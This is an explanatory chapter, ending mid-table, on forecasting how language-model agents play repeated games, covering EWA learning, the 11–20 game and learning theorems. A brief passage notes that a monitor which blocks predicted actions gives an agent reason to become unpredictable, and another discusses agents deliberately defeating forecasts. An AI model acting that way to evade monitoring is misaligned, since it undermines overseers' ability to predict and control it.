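This approach infers the agent's beliefs from its reasoning, then uses the payoffs to predict its action, so it can make forecasts for games the agent has never played.

An agent's action can match its stated belief about the opponent even if the belief didn't cause the action. To test this, the forecaster can change the description of the opponent and see whether the stated belief and the action both change. If only the stated belief changes, the forecaster should rely on the agent's past actions instead of its explanations.

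## Forecasting repeated play

A level describes play in a single round, but many agents face the same opponent repeatedly. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns more in that round whatever the other player does. Gill and Rosokha point out that every player from level 1 up should therefore defect in every round. Yet people often cooperate in this game, and so do some language models.

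Players who meet again can learn from what the opponent did earlier. They also acquire a reputation, so a choice that raises their payoff now may lower it later. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents that look only at the current round will generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on later payoffs. A known last round also affects play, because nobody can retaliate after it. If both players expect to defect in the last round, cooperating in the round before won't earn them cooperation later, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier round, back to the first, is called backward induction.

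A single early event can affect how an agent plays the rest of a game. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4, now an old model, never cooperated again after the defection. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

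A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a game, so it can learn from earlier rounds only if the scaffolding keeps those rounds in the prompt. Before choosing a model of learning, a forecaster should check how much of the history the deployed agent will see.

### Experience-weighted attraction

The best-known learning model of this kind is experience-weighted attraction, or EWA, which Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, proposed for people. Each action has an attraction, a number that rises when the action does well. The logit formula then turns attractions into probabilities, with attractions in place of expected payoffs. After each round t, the model updates an experience weight N and every action's attraction:

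N(t) = φ × (1 − κ) × N(t − 1) + 1

new attraction = [φ × N(t − 1) × old attraction + w × payoff] / N(t)

The payoff is what the action earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual move. The weight w is 1 for the action the player took and δ (delta) for the others, so δ measures how much a player learns from actions not taken. The parameter φ (phi) controls memory. When φ is 0, only the latest round counts, and when it is near 1, old experience keeps most of its weight. The last parameter, κ (kappa), determines whether attractions behave like running averages of past payoffs (κ = 0) or running totals (κ = 1).

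Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. All attractions start at 0 and N starts at 1. The agent plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 3. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) gives φ = 0.8, κ = 0.75 and a precision of 1 as roughly typical of people. With these values and δ = 0.5, the update is

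- N = 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 + 1 = 1.2
- rock: (0 + 1 × −1) / 1.2 = −0.83
- paper: (0 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.2 = 0
- scissors: (0 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.2 = 1.25

The logit formula gives the middle row of the next table. The other rows repeat the calculation for the two extreme values of δ.

| δ | Rock next | Paper next | Scissors next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 20.3% | 70.9% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 7.3% | 89.5% |

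With δ = 0, the agent uses reinforcement learning. It learns only from its own rewards, so it avoids rock but has no reason to prefer scissors to paper. With δ = 1, it evaluates every action against the opponent's past moves, as in belief learning, where a player forms beliefs about the opponent and responds to them. Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and predicted the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5. EWA usually predicted better than either reinforcement or belief learning alone, although belief learning did better in some games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

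EWA doesn't specify the initial attractions, so a forecaster can set them using an assumed level of reasoning. Trencsenyi and colleagues used a cognitive hierarchy model to do this in their benchmark for language-model agents, and *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) does the same with τ = 1.5. The assumed depth of reasoning then determines the first-round forecast, and experience gradually outweighs it in later rounds.

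Both studies use a self-tuning version, which calculates φ from how surprising the opponent's latest move was:

φ = 1 − ½ × sum of (frequency of each move so far − 1 if just played, 0 if not)²

If an opponent plays rock nine times and then paper, the frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, and φ falls to 1 − ½ × (0.81 + 0.81) = 0.19, so the model discards most of its old experience as soon as the opponent appears to change strategy. If the opponent had played rock a tenth time, φ would have stayed at 1.

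Plain EWA keeps one attraction per action, regardless of what was just played, which is a weakness against an opponent whose moves follow a pattern. In the worked example, it now favours scissors because the opponent played paper. An opponent that cycles from rock to paper to scissors will play scissors next, so scissors only ties. To beat such an opponent consistently, an agent has to learn which move follows which.

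### Rock-paper-scissors over 300 rounds

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied whether people and language models notice such patterns. Both played 300-round games against 15 bots, with the payoffs from the example above. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the player's previous move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered the move they predicted.

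The human data came from an earlier experiment with 411 people. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, all of which can reason before answering. Each played 20 games against every bot, or 90,000 rounds in total.

Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people. They found the simpler bots' patterns sooner, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. People and GPT OSS 120B won only about as often as chance against the three most complex fixed-rule bots, while the other models failed only against the hardest of them. GPT OSS 120B also got worse as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it could not use a long history. Sobotka and colleagues also found that belief updating got worse over a game, so a learning model that assumes steady improvement can predict that an agent will improve when it is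 getting worse.

The language models had an advantage over people because their prompts listed every previous round, while people saw only the latest result and had to remember the rest. This may explain some of the difference between them.

Wang and colleagues then compared four ways of predicting each player's next move:

- equilibrium, which gives each move a probability of one third
- an extended EWA model with separate attractions for every possible history of the last two rounds, which also allows for an opponent that reasons about the player
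- a recurrent neural network, which learns patterns in sequences without any theory of how the player thinks
- short programs found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score well

The search used half of the games and rewarded programs for predicting well and for being simple. On the other half, the researchers fitted each model's parameters to some games and scored its predictions on the rest. The score is roughly the average probability that a model gave to the move the player made, so equilibrium always scores 33.3%.

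All the other methods clearly beat equilibrium for every type of player. The programs also beat the extended EWA model for every type. They predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the neural network did, and predicted the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 better. The neural network probably overfitted, learning accidental features of the games used to train it.

The extended version of EWA may have lost partly because it divides experience among too many histories. Two rounds of rock-paper-scissors have 81 possible histories, so each comes up fewer than four times on average in a 300-round game. The model therefore predicts slow learning unless a few histories keep recurring. The result counts against this version of EWA rather than learning models in general, since the winning programs are learning models too.

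Even a good program fails to predict much of the behaviour. A simple one for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 49.1%, and 46.2% on games with payoffs ten times as large. The tests used the same 15 bots as the search, so they don't show how well the programs would predict play against a new kind of opponent. For every method, the researchers reported the best of three attempts as judged on the test games, so all the scores are slightly too high.

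### The same level, but different memories

For each type of player, Wang and colleagues examined the simplest program that scored within half a percentage point of the best. These programs all predict the opponent's next move from its past moves and favour the best response to that move. None models the opponent as predicting the player in return. By that test, people and all four language models are level-1 players.

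The programs differ in how they record the opponent's past:

| | Size of opponent model | What it tracks | Learns from moves not played |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 numbers | How often the opponent plays each move | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 numbers | How often the opponent plays each move | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 9 numbers | What follows each move | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 numbers | What follows each pair of moves | Yes |

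A forecaster who knew only that these players were at level 1 would expect them to play alike. Against the cycling opponent, however, a player who tracks only frequencies sees each move a third of the time and has nothing to respond to. The nine-number table shows that paper follows rock. In the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each observation moves the table part of the way towards what just happened:

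new probability = old probability + rate × (1 if the opponent played the move, otherwise 0, − old probability)

With a rate of 0.3 and a starting value of one third, the probability of paper after rock reaches 53% after one observation and 77% after three. The opponent plays rock about every third round, so three observations take about nine rounds. A 27-number table can detect longer patterns but takes longer to fill, because each pair of moves comes up less often than a single move.

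Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' higher win rates to their larger opponent models, but another difference between the programs could also explain them. All the programs except the one for GPT OSS 120B keep a table of how well each reply has worked after different situations, and the language models' programs update it even for moves the player did not choose. In EWA terms, δ is zero in the program for people and above zero in the others. This could matter most against the two bots where the stronger models had their largest advantage over people, because those bots choose their next move according to whether they won, lost or tied, and the tables of opponent moves don't record results.

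The finding that everyone is at level 1 also depends on the opponents. Reasoning about a bot's predictions would help against only eight of the bots, because the other seven follow fixed rules. If one of the eight has detected that a player repeats rock after winning, it will play paper, and a level-2 player would answer with scissors. Even the strongest models showed little sign of this reasoning, winning only slightly more than a third of rounds against the two hardest of the eight.

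A program found for one language model can help predict another. With refitted parameters, the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' play almost as well as their own model's. The program for people predicted the language models' play significantly less well. A forecaster with little data on a new agent would do better to start from a program for a similar agent than from a human learning model.

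### When an agent follows a habit

Older models adapted much less. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports a tournament in which six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) played 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The payoffs made it optimal to play paper half the time, but both the models and the people in an earlier experiment chose the three moves about equally often. The prompt did not list the exact payoffs, so players had to learn them from feedback.

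The models then played two bots, each of which followed its rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The first bot repeated its move after winning and "upgraded" after losing, switching to the move that beats its previous one. The second "downgraded" after winning, switching to the move that its previous one beats, and repeated its move after losing.

| | Bot that stays after winning | Bot that downgrades after winning |
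|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Six language models | +4.5 | −6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | +7.0 | −20.3 |

The figures show average wins minus losses. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to work out their opponents' strategies. Many of the models usually downgraded after a loss, which can explain both columns. A model that plays rock and loses to paper then switches to scissors. The first bot stays with paper, so the model wins. The second bot downgrades from paper to rock, so the model loses again and keeps losing as long as both sides follow their rules.

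For an agent like this, a table of what it does after each win, loss and tie could predict its play better than either a level or a learning model. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested learned from their opponents, but they played games six times as long against bots that were more regular, so the two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from progress in the models. In Zheng and colleagues' study, each model also played each bot only three times, so the averages for individual models are rough.

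The language models were similarly rigid in the prisoner's dilemma. Zheng and colleagues told them either the exact number of rounds or the probability of another round after each one. A game with zero probability of another round is the same as a one-round game, and people cooperated about equally often in both, at 9% and 10%. The models cooperated 33% of the time when told that the chance of another round was zero and 16% when told that there would be one round. For Claude 3.5, the rates were 100% and 37.5%. Raising the chance of another round from 50% to 75% increased cooperation from 27% to 38% among people, but the models stayed at about 38%.

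### Contributions that don't fall

Public goods games test whether agents change their behaviour as their group gains experience. In the version Teo used, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6, but the group receives 1.6 in total. Players at level 1 and above should contribute nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and contribute less over time. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

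Teo ran the game with 360 configurations of Qwen 2.5, combining six model sizes, five temperatures, two levels of compression, versions with and without instruction tuning, and three styles of prompt. Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The settings affected different parts of the behaviour:

| Setting | Spread in round 1 | Average in round 1 | Average in rounds 6–10 |
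|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Wider | No clear effect | Lower |
| Higher temperature | Wider | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Instruction tuning | No clear effect | Higher | Higher |
| Compression (4 or 8 bits) | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Cooperative or competitive wording | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Instruction tuning had the largest effect on the opening contribution. Although wording had no overall effect, competitive wording lowered opening contributions in the larger models but not in the smaller ones.

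No combination reproduced the human decline. Averaged by model size, contributions rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions declined in only a few configurations, all of them 3-billion-parameter models with competitive wording, and the steepest decline was only 0.63. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level for the type of game and keep it from round to round.

Another of his tests complicates this conclusion. He told the models how much the others would contribute on average and asked how much they would contribute themselves. The largest model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, about the same as people. It could therefore adjust to others when the prompt stated what they would do.

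Flat contributions don't prove that an agent has stopped learning, because each group consisted of copies of the same model. Suppose every player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 for each token in the others' average. If all four start at 10, each then contributes 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 again, even though each is responding to the others. Human groups contain selfish players as well as cooperative ones, so contributors can see others giving less and reduce their own contributions. A better test would put the agent in a group whose other members steadily reduce their contributions.

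The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it had a fixed length. But when the prompt included "This is the final round", the model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. It responded to the type of ending but not to its details, like the models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

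Allowing punishment also affected people and AI agents differently. When people can pay to reduce one another's earnings, their final-round contributions rise by about 12 tokens. In Teo's groups of AI agents, final-round contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. A forecaster can't assume that a rule that sustains cooperation among people will sustain it among AI agents.

Teo tested fairly small models from 2024 and prompted them to answer with only a number. Larger models behave differently. Teo cites Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known length. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a three-player public goods game for ten rounds. Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell to low levels by the end.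 Their prompts assigned some players a selfish personality, which may have contributed to the fall.

### Levels over whole strategies

Levels can still be useful in a repeated game if they apply to strategies for the whole game instead of to single rounds. Gill and Rosokha developed this approach for a prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with 75% probability. Their players choose one of ten strategies in advance, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. A level-0 player picks a strategy at random, and a player at each higher level picks the best response to the level below.

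Three strategies are enough to see how this works. In the experiment's payoffs, mutual defection earns each player 25, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 50 while the cooperator earns 12. Take the version where mutual cooperation earns 48 each. The game lasts four rounds on average, so the expected totals are:

| | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
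|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 200 | 125 | 141.7 |
| Always cooperate | 48 | 192 | 192 | 144.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 87 | 192 | 192 | 157.0 |

A level-1 player chooses tit-for-tat, which has the highest average against random strategies. If mutual cooperation earns only 32, tit-for-tat's average falls to 114.3 and the player chooses constant defection instead. Applying levels to single rounds would predict constant defection in both versions. Applying levels to whole strategies can still produce ties. A level-2 player who expects tit-for-tat earns 192 from either tit-for-tat or constant cooperation, so the level doesn't predict which they will choose.

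In the experiment itself, the students played 25 of these repeated games with changing partners. Gill and Rosokha classified them by strategy and stated belief, allowing for payoffs about 11% to 12% below the best possible:

| | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Consistent with both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Consistent with neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

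The shift towards level 2 shows that a player's level can change with experience even when it is defined over whole strategies. About a third of the students fitted neither level, and the model did not include levels above 2.

Gill and Rosokha's method would suit a language-model agent, because a forecaster can ask the agent to choose from a list of strategies and to estimate how likely its opponent is to use each one. The forecaster would then have to check that the agent plays the strategy it chose. Inferring the strategy from moves alone is harder. Huynh and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise four strategies. Win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that worked and changes one that did not, made up 34.1% of its confident classifications of GPT-4o's play. But if both players cooperate in every round, their moves fit win-stay-lose-shift, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation equally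 well. These three strategies lead to different moves only after a player defects, so test games need an opponent that sometimes defects.

### Choosing between a fixed level and a learning model

In the first round, the agent has no history to learn from, so the natural forecast combines a level with the agent's belief about its opponent. This may also be enough for later rounds if the scaffolding removes the history from the prompt. Otherwise, the forecaster can test whether history matters by giving the agent two prompts that differ only in the record of the opponent's moves. If the agent makes the same choices after both, a fixed level or a table of its usual choices will probably predict as well as a learning model, with fewer parameters to estimate.

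If the choices differ, the forecaster should find out how much of the record the agent uses. Playing it against three opponents helps. The first favours one move, the second bases its next move on its last one, and the third bases its next move on its last two. An agent that beats only the first probably tracks how often each move is played, and plain EWA may describe it adequately. If the agent beats the others, the forecaster needs a model that records which moves follow which. The opponents should also change their rules partway through at least some games, because an agent can learn a pattern quickly and still be slow to abandon it.

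The choice between a fixed level and experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learning can depend on which better predicts later rounds and games against opponents not used in the fitting. With only a few short games, a fixed level may predict better even if the agent learns, because EWA has four parameters to estimate as well as the starting attractions. Neither model represents the approach of a known last round, so testing its effect requires separate games, some with an announced last round and some without.

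Wang and colleagues gave their models the true history before each prediction, so their scores apply to forecasts one round ahead. To predict round 100 before the game starts, a forecaster instead has to simulate both players many times and count how often each action occurs in that round. An early error changes the simulated opponent's replies as well as the agent's, so the forecast for round 100 is likely to be much less certain than the one for round 2.

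## Agents that react to being predicted

A forecaster sometimes plays against the agent it is predicting, as when a firm forecasts the bids of a rival's agent in order to outbid it. Acting on the forecast changes the situation the agent faces. An agent that expects this may change its action and make the forecast wrong.

### The 11–20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game that makes this chain of reasoning easy to follow. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if they asked for exactly one less than the other player. Kader and Lee later gave the game to language models.

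Starting from the anchor of 20, each best reply is one lower than the last, down to 11. Nobody can ask for 10, so the best reply to 11 is 20, and the chain starts again.

Suppose a forecaster playing this game predicts that the agent is at level 2 and will ask for 18. The forecaster then asks for 17, the level-3 choice, which pays 37 if the forecast is right. But an agent that expects this will ask for 16, the level-4 choice, and get 36, leaving the forecaster with 17. A forecaster who expects that will ask for 15, and the two can continue round the cycle forever. Whichever single number the forecaster predicts, an agent that anticipates the forecaster's reply does better by asking for a different one.

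In the game's symmetric equilibrium, players therefore choose at random. They will randomize among several numbers only if those numbers all earn the same on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns the same if the opponent asks for 20 exactly 5% of the time, because 19 + 20 × 5% = 20. By the same calculation, the opponent must ask for 19 with probability 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20% and 16 with 25%, which leaves 25% for 15. An agent that read this forecast would still have no reason to depart from it.

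The 108 economics students who played the game behaved differently:

| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

Most of the students stopped after one to three steps, and only six mentioned in their explanations that the chain returns to 20. Someone who predicted this and asked for 17 against them would have earned 17 + 20 × 30% = 23 on average, compared with 20 in equilibrium. People don't seem to reason much further with repetition. Lindner and Sutter found similarly shallow reasoning in repeated play in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*.

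The stopping point depends on the rules, though. Arad and Rubinstein also tried a version in which a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the opponent asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, but the most common request moved from 17 to 19, which 47% of players chose.

### When the chain settles

A forecast still holds after this kind of reasoning if the forecast action is the agent's best response to the forecaster's best response. The two actions are then best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium. In the work-or-shirk game, the forecast that B will shirk holds because a forecaster in A's position who expects it will work, and B's best response to that is to shirk.

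More than one forecast can be stable. If a market has room for only one firm, a forecaster who predicts that the agent will enter stays out, which makes entering the agent's best choice. Predicting that the agent will stay out is just as stable, because the forecaster then enters and the agent does best by staying out. The forecaster can't choose between these forecasts by reasoning about best replies, and needs evidence about the agent instead.

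In a game with finitely many actions and one best reply to each, the chain either settles like this or cycles. It must cycle if no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, as in the 11–20 game and rock-paper-scissors. It can also cycle without reaching an equilibrium that does exist. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that earned points only when both players chose it, both choosing it would be an equilibrium, but a chain starting from rock would still cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

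### How randomising limits accuracy

An agent can avoid the chase by randomising. Suppose it plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, independently of anything the forecaster can observe. If the forecaster predicts the three moves with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the chance of a correct prediction is

q₁/3 + q₂/3 + q₃/3 = 1/3

The forecaster may get lucky for a while, but no method can be right more than a third of the time on average. In general, average accuracy can't exceed the probability of the agent's most common action, which is 25% in the 11–20 equilibrium. A forecast that gives the correct probability of each action is still as good as any forecast can be.

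The limit applies only to agents that actually randomise. The programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to language models' rock-paper-scissors play predicted moves with accuracy well above one third. A language model's randomness also comes from software that draws tokens, so someone with the same model, prompt and random seed could in principle reproduce the draw, though an opponent normally has none of these.

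### When players learn to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly will learn the probabilities of each other's actions. The players repeat the same game forever and see one another's actions. Each knows their own payoffs and starts with a belief about the others' strategies. A strategy gives the probability of each action after any history of play. Players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff, giving less weight to payoffs in later rounds.

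The crucial condition is that each player's initial belief gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, though a slightly weaker condition is enough. The players' forecasts then become accurate in the long run, and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

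Suppose an opponent always plays heads, and a player initially gives this a 1% probability and gives a 99% probability to the opponent flipping a fair coin. Each time the opponent plays heads, the odds in favour of "always heads" double. After ten rounds the odds are 1,024 to 99, and the player forecasts heads with a probability of about 96%. If the player's initial beliefs had lacked this grain of truth, giving "always heads" zero probability, the forecast would always have stayed at 50%.

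### Why learning and optimising conflict

The condition is hard to meet when the opponent is also learning. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed this for two players who know the payoffs and best-respond to their beliefs. He supposed that each player has a set of ordinary strategies, for instance all those below some limit on complexity, and asked for two things:

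- whichever ordinary strategies the players use, each can learn to predict the other
- each player has a best response that is itself an ordinary strategy

The sets must also be neutral. Among other things, they can't depend on the payoffs, and they must treat all players alike and all actions alike. If a set contains a strategy, it must also contain trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If a set contains a randomising strategy, it must also contain a deterministic one that uses only actions the randomising one might choose.

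Nachbar proved that no beliefs can satisfy both requirements for both players if neither has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative) and both care little enough about the future. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the result holds however patient the players are. The argument for that game is short:

1. Suppose some deterministic strategy in the set is a best response to the matching player's belief.
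2. A variant of that strategy produces the opposite side in every round, and neutrality puts it in the opponent's set.
3. If the opponent uses the variant, the matching player loses every round.
4. A player who could learn to predict these losses would do better with another strategy, so the original strategy was not a best response after all.

Allowing randomised strategies doesn't help, because if a randomised strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it mixes.

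Nachbar gives an example in which each player considers only three possibilities: the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a coin each round. One best response is to see what the opponent plays in the first round, then always play the side that beats it. Suppose both begin with heads. The player who wins by matching stays with heads, while the other switches permanently to tails. The matching player now sees one heads followed by only tails, and of the three possibilities, only coin tossing fits. That player therefore forecasts 50:50 forever, sees no reason to change, and loses every round after the first.

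The theorem doesn't show that learning must fail, or even that it is likely to. Nachbar later extended it to more general conditions in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022), Norman replied that players only need to be able to learn the optimal strategies in the set, not all of them. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to play an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

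### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young reached a stronger conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), without restricting the players' initial beliefs or how they learn. They start from a two-player game such as matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss and each player randomizes over all their actions in every equilibrium. They add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. Each player sees only their own payoffs and must predict the other's behavior from the actions observed so far.

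The matching player's payoffs might be:

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays heads | 1.03 | −0.98 |
| Player plays tails | −1.01 | 1.02 |

If both players predicted well, neither could settle on one side, because the other would foresee it and take advantage. Good prediction therefore requires both to randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both sides have exactly the same expected payoff. Considering a single round, the payoffs here are equal only if the player forecasts heads with probability 2.00/4.04, or about 49.505%. At a forecast of 49.6%, heads earns 0.017 and tails 0.013, so the player must choose heads every time.

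After any given history, the forecast does not depend on the randomly drawn payoffs, so the chance that it exactly equals the required number is zero. Most of Foster and Young's proof extends this argument to players who care about later rounds. They conclude that, if the random amounts are small enough, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. The prediction errors are substantial and occur in a positive fraction of rounds.

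### Strategies that can predict themselves

Kalai and Lehrer's result would apply widely given a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) constructed such a set in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. It contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out and the strategies of Bayesian players who consider every strategy in the set possible.

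The construction depends on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given number. The program can query the same oracle, even about itself. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output whichever the oracle reports as less likely. Any fixed answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random, half the time each way. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Randomness also resolves the regress in the 11–20 equilibrium.

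Leike and colleagues also considered players who don't know what game they are in. Bayesian players can then get stuck with a poor strategy. In one example based on matching pennies, one agent repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and wins a third of the time. The second agent could win every round, but it believes that any change would reduce its reward to zero forever, so it never experiments. Agents that use Thompson sampling do explore, because they pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. Over time, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response approaches 1.

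Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Bayesian players in known repeated games. They supplied the proof and extended the construction to games with more than two actions. They also explain that the construction avoids the earlier difficulties because the set may leave out the deterministic versions of its best responses, which Nachbar's neutrality conditions would require it to include. The result is also consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which covers almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range, because the payoffs that a program can compute are a negligible part of such a range.

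None of this provides a usable forecasting method. All the players must share the same oracle, and a computer can only approach the oracle's answers over time, with no way to tell how close it is. The theorems also don't establish how many rounds the players need. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical".

### A forecaster who only watches

The conflict Nachbar identified arises because the same player has to predict and optimise. A forecaster who only watches doesn't choose an action in the game, so the forecast doesn't affect how the agent plays. Foster and Young similarly note that an observer may see regularities in play that the players can't predict.

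Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two such players play matching pennies. The matching player starts as if the opponent had already played heads 1.5 times and tails twice, and the other player starts with the reverse. The matching player then plays 3 tails, then 7 heads, then 11 tails, then 15 heads. Over these 36 rounds, the opponent's forecast of heads stays between 31% and 67%. An observer who expected the matching player to repeat its last move would be right in 32 of 35 rounds.

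An observer can also use the learning part of Kalai and Lehrer's argument. Suppose the observer gives equal initial weight to 20 models of the agent and updates by Bayes' rule. The combined forecast always gives the observed actions at least one twentieth of the probability that the best model gave them. Its log-likelihood over the whole game is therefore at most ln 20, or about 3.0, below that model's. This holds even if none of the models is exactly right, but the combined forecast's log-likelihood cannot exceed the best model's.

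No forecasting method works against every possible agent, even if the forecaster only observes. Nachbar points out that for any method, some strategy always does the opposite of whatever the method rates as more likely. An agent could follow that strategy deliberately only if it saw the forecasts or could calculate them. This becomes a practical risk if the forecaster publishes the forecasts or acts on them. For example, a monitoring system that blocks the actions it predicts gives the agent a reason to become unpredictable.

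### Agents with limited reasoning

Foster and Young's result depends on players optimising perfectly. In their game, a forecast of 49.6% instead of 49.505% makes a rational player choose heads every time to gain 0.004. An agent that follows the quantal response rule with λ = 1 would choose heads about 50.1% of the time. Its probabilities would barely change, so the impossibility argument doesn't apply to it.

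Nachbar's conflict is harder to avoid. He shows that it remains for sufficiently impatient players even if they can use only strategies that a finite program can carry out, including programs that toss coins. Players with suitable beliefs can then learn to predict one another, but no permitted program stays close to a best response throughout the game. Like Arad and Rubinstein's students, agents with limited reasoning will therefore often leave patterns that a better forecaster can exploit.

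A forecaster who has to play against such an agent needs to estimate how likely it is to anticipate the forecast. Suppose that in the 11–20 game, the agent asks for 16 if it anticipates the forecaster, with probability q, and otherwise asks for 18. The forecaster's two natural replies earn:

- asking for 17: 17 + 20 × (1 − q)
- asking for 15: 15 + 20 × q

Asking for 17 is better when q is below 55%. Some language models change their play when told that their opponent is an AI, so q may depend on how the prompt describes the forecaster.

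## Scoring level-k forecasts against equilibrium and learned predictors

A level-k forecast is worth making only if it predicts better than the alternatives. These include the game's equilibrium, which requires no data about the agent, and a learned predictor, which is a statistical model trained on records of play without assuming how the agent reasons. To compare them fairly, the forecaster must score all three by the same rule on the same choices.

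### Fixing the forecast in advance

Before the agent plays, the forecaster writes down a probability for every action. This requires fixing anything that could be adjusted later, including the anchor, the share of each level and the noise model. An equilibrium forecast also needs a rule for choosing among equilibria, because many games have more than one.

The forecaster should then test the model on held-out choices, which were not used to fit it. New choices in a familiar game show only whether the agent repeats itself. The forecaster has to hold out whole games to find out whether the model can forecast an unfamiliar game, and whole agents to find out whether it works for an unfamiliar agent.

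Cross-validation helps when data are scarce. The forecaster splits the games into, say, ten groups, fits the model to nine and scores it on the tenth, then repeats this until every group has been scored once.

### A worked example with the log score

The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent took, averaged over all the choices. A forecast that was certain and right every time would score 0, and all others would score lower.

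Overconfidence lowers the score. If an agent cooperates 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores −0.76. Both forecasts would have the same share of correct guesses, because both amount to guessing "cooperate" every time.

Suppose an agent is about to play the 11–20 game, with its bonus for naming exactly one less than the opponent. From trials in other games, the forecaster puts 20% on level 1 (naming 19), 50% on level 2 (18) and 20% on level 3 (17), and spreads the other 10% evenly over all ten numbers. The agent then plays 100 times, with these invented results:

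| | 11–14 (each) | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
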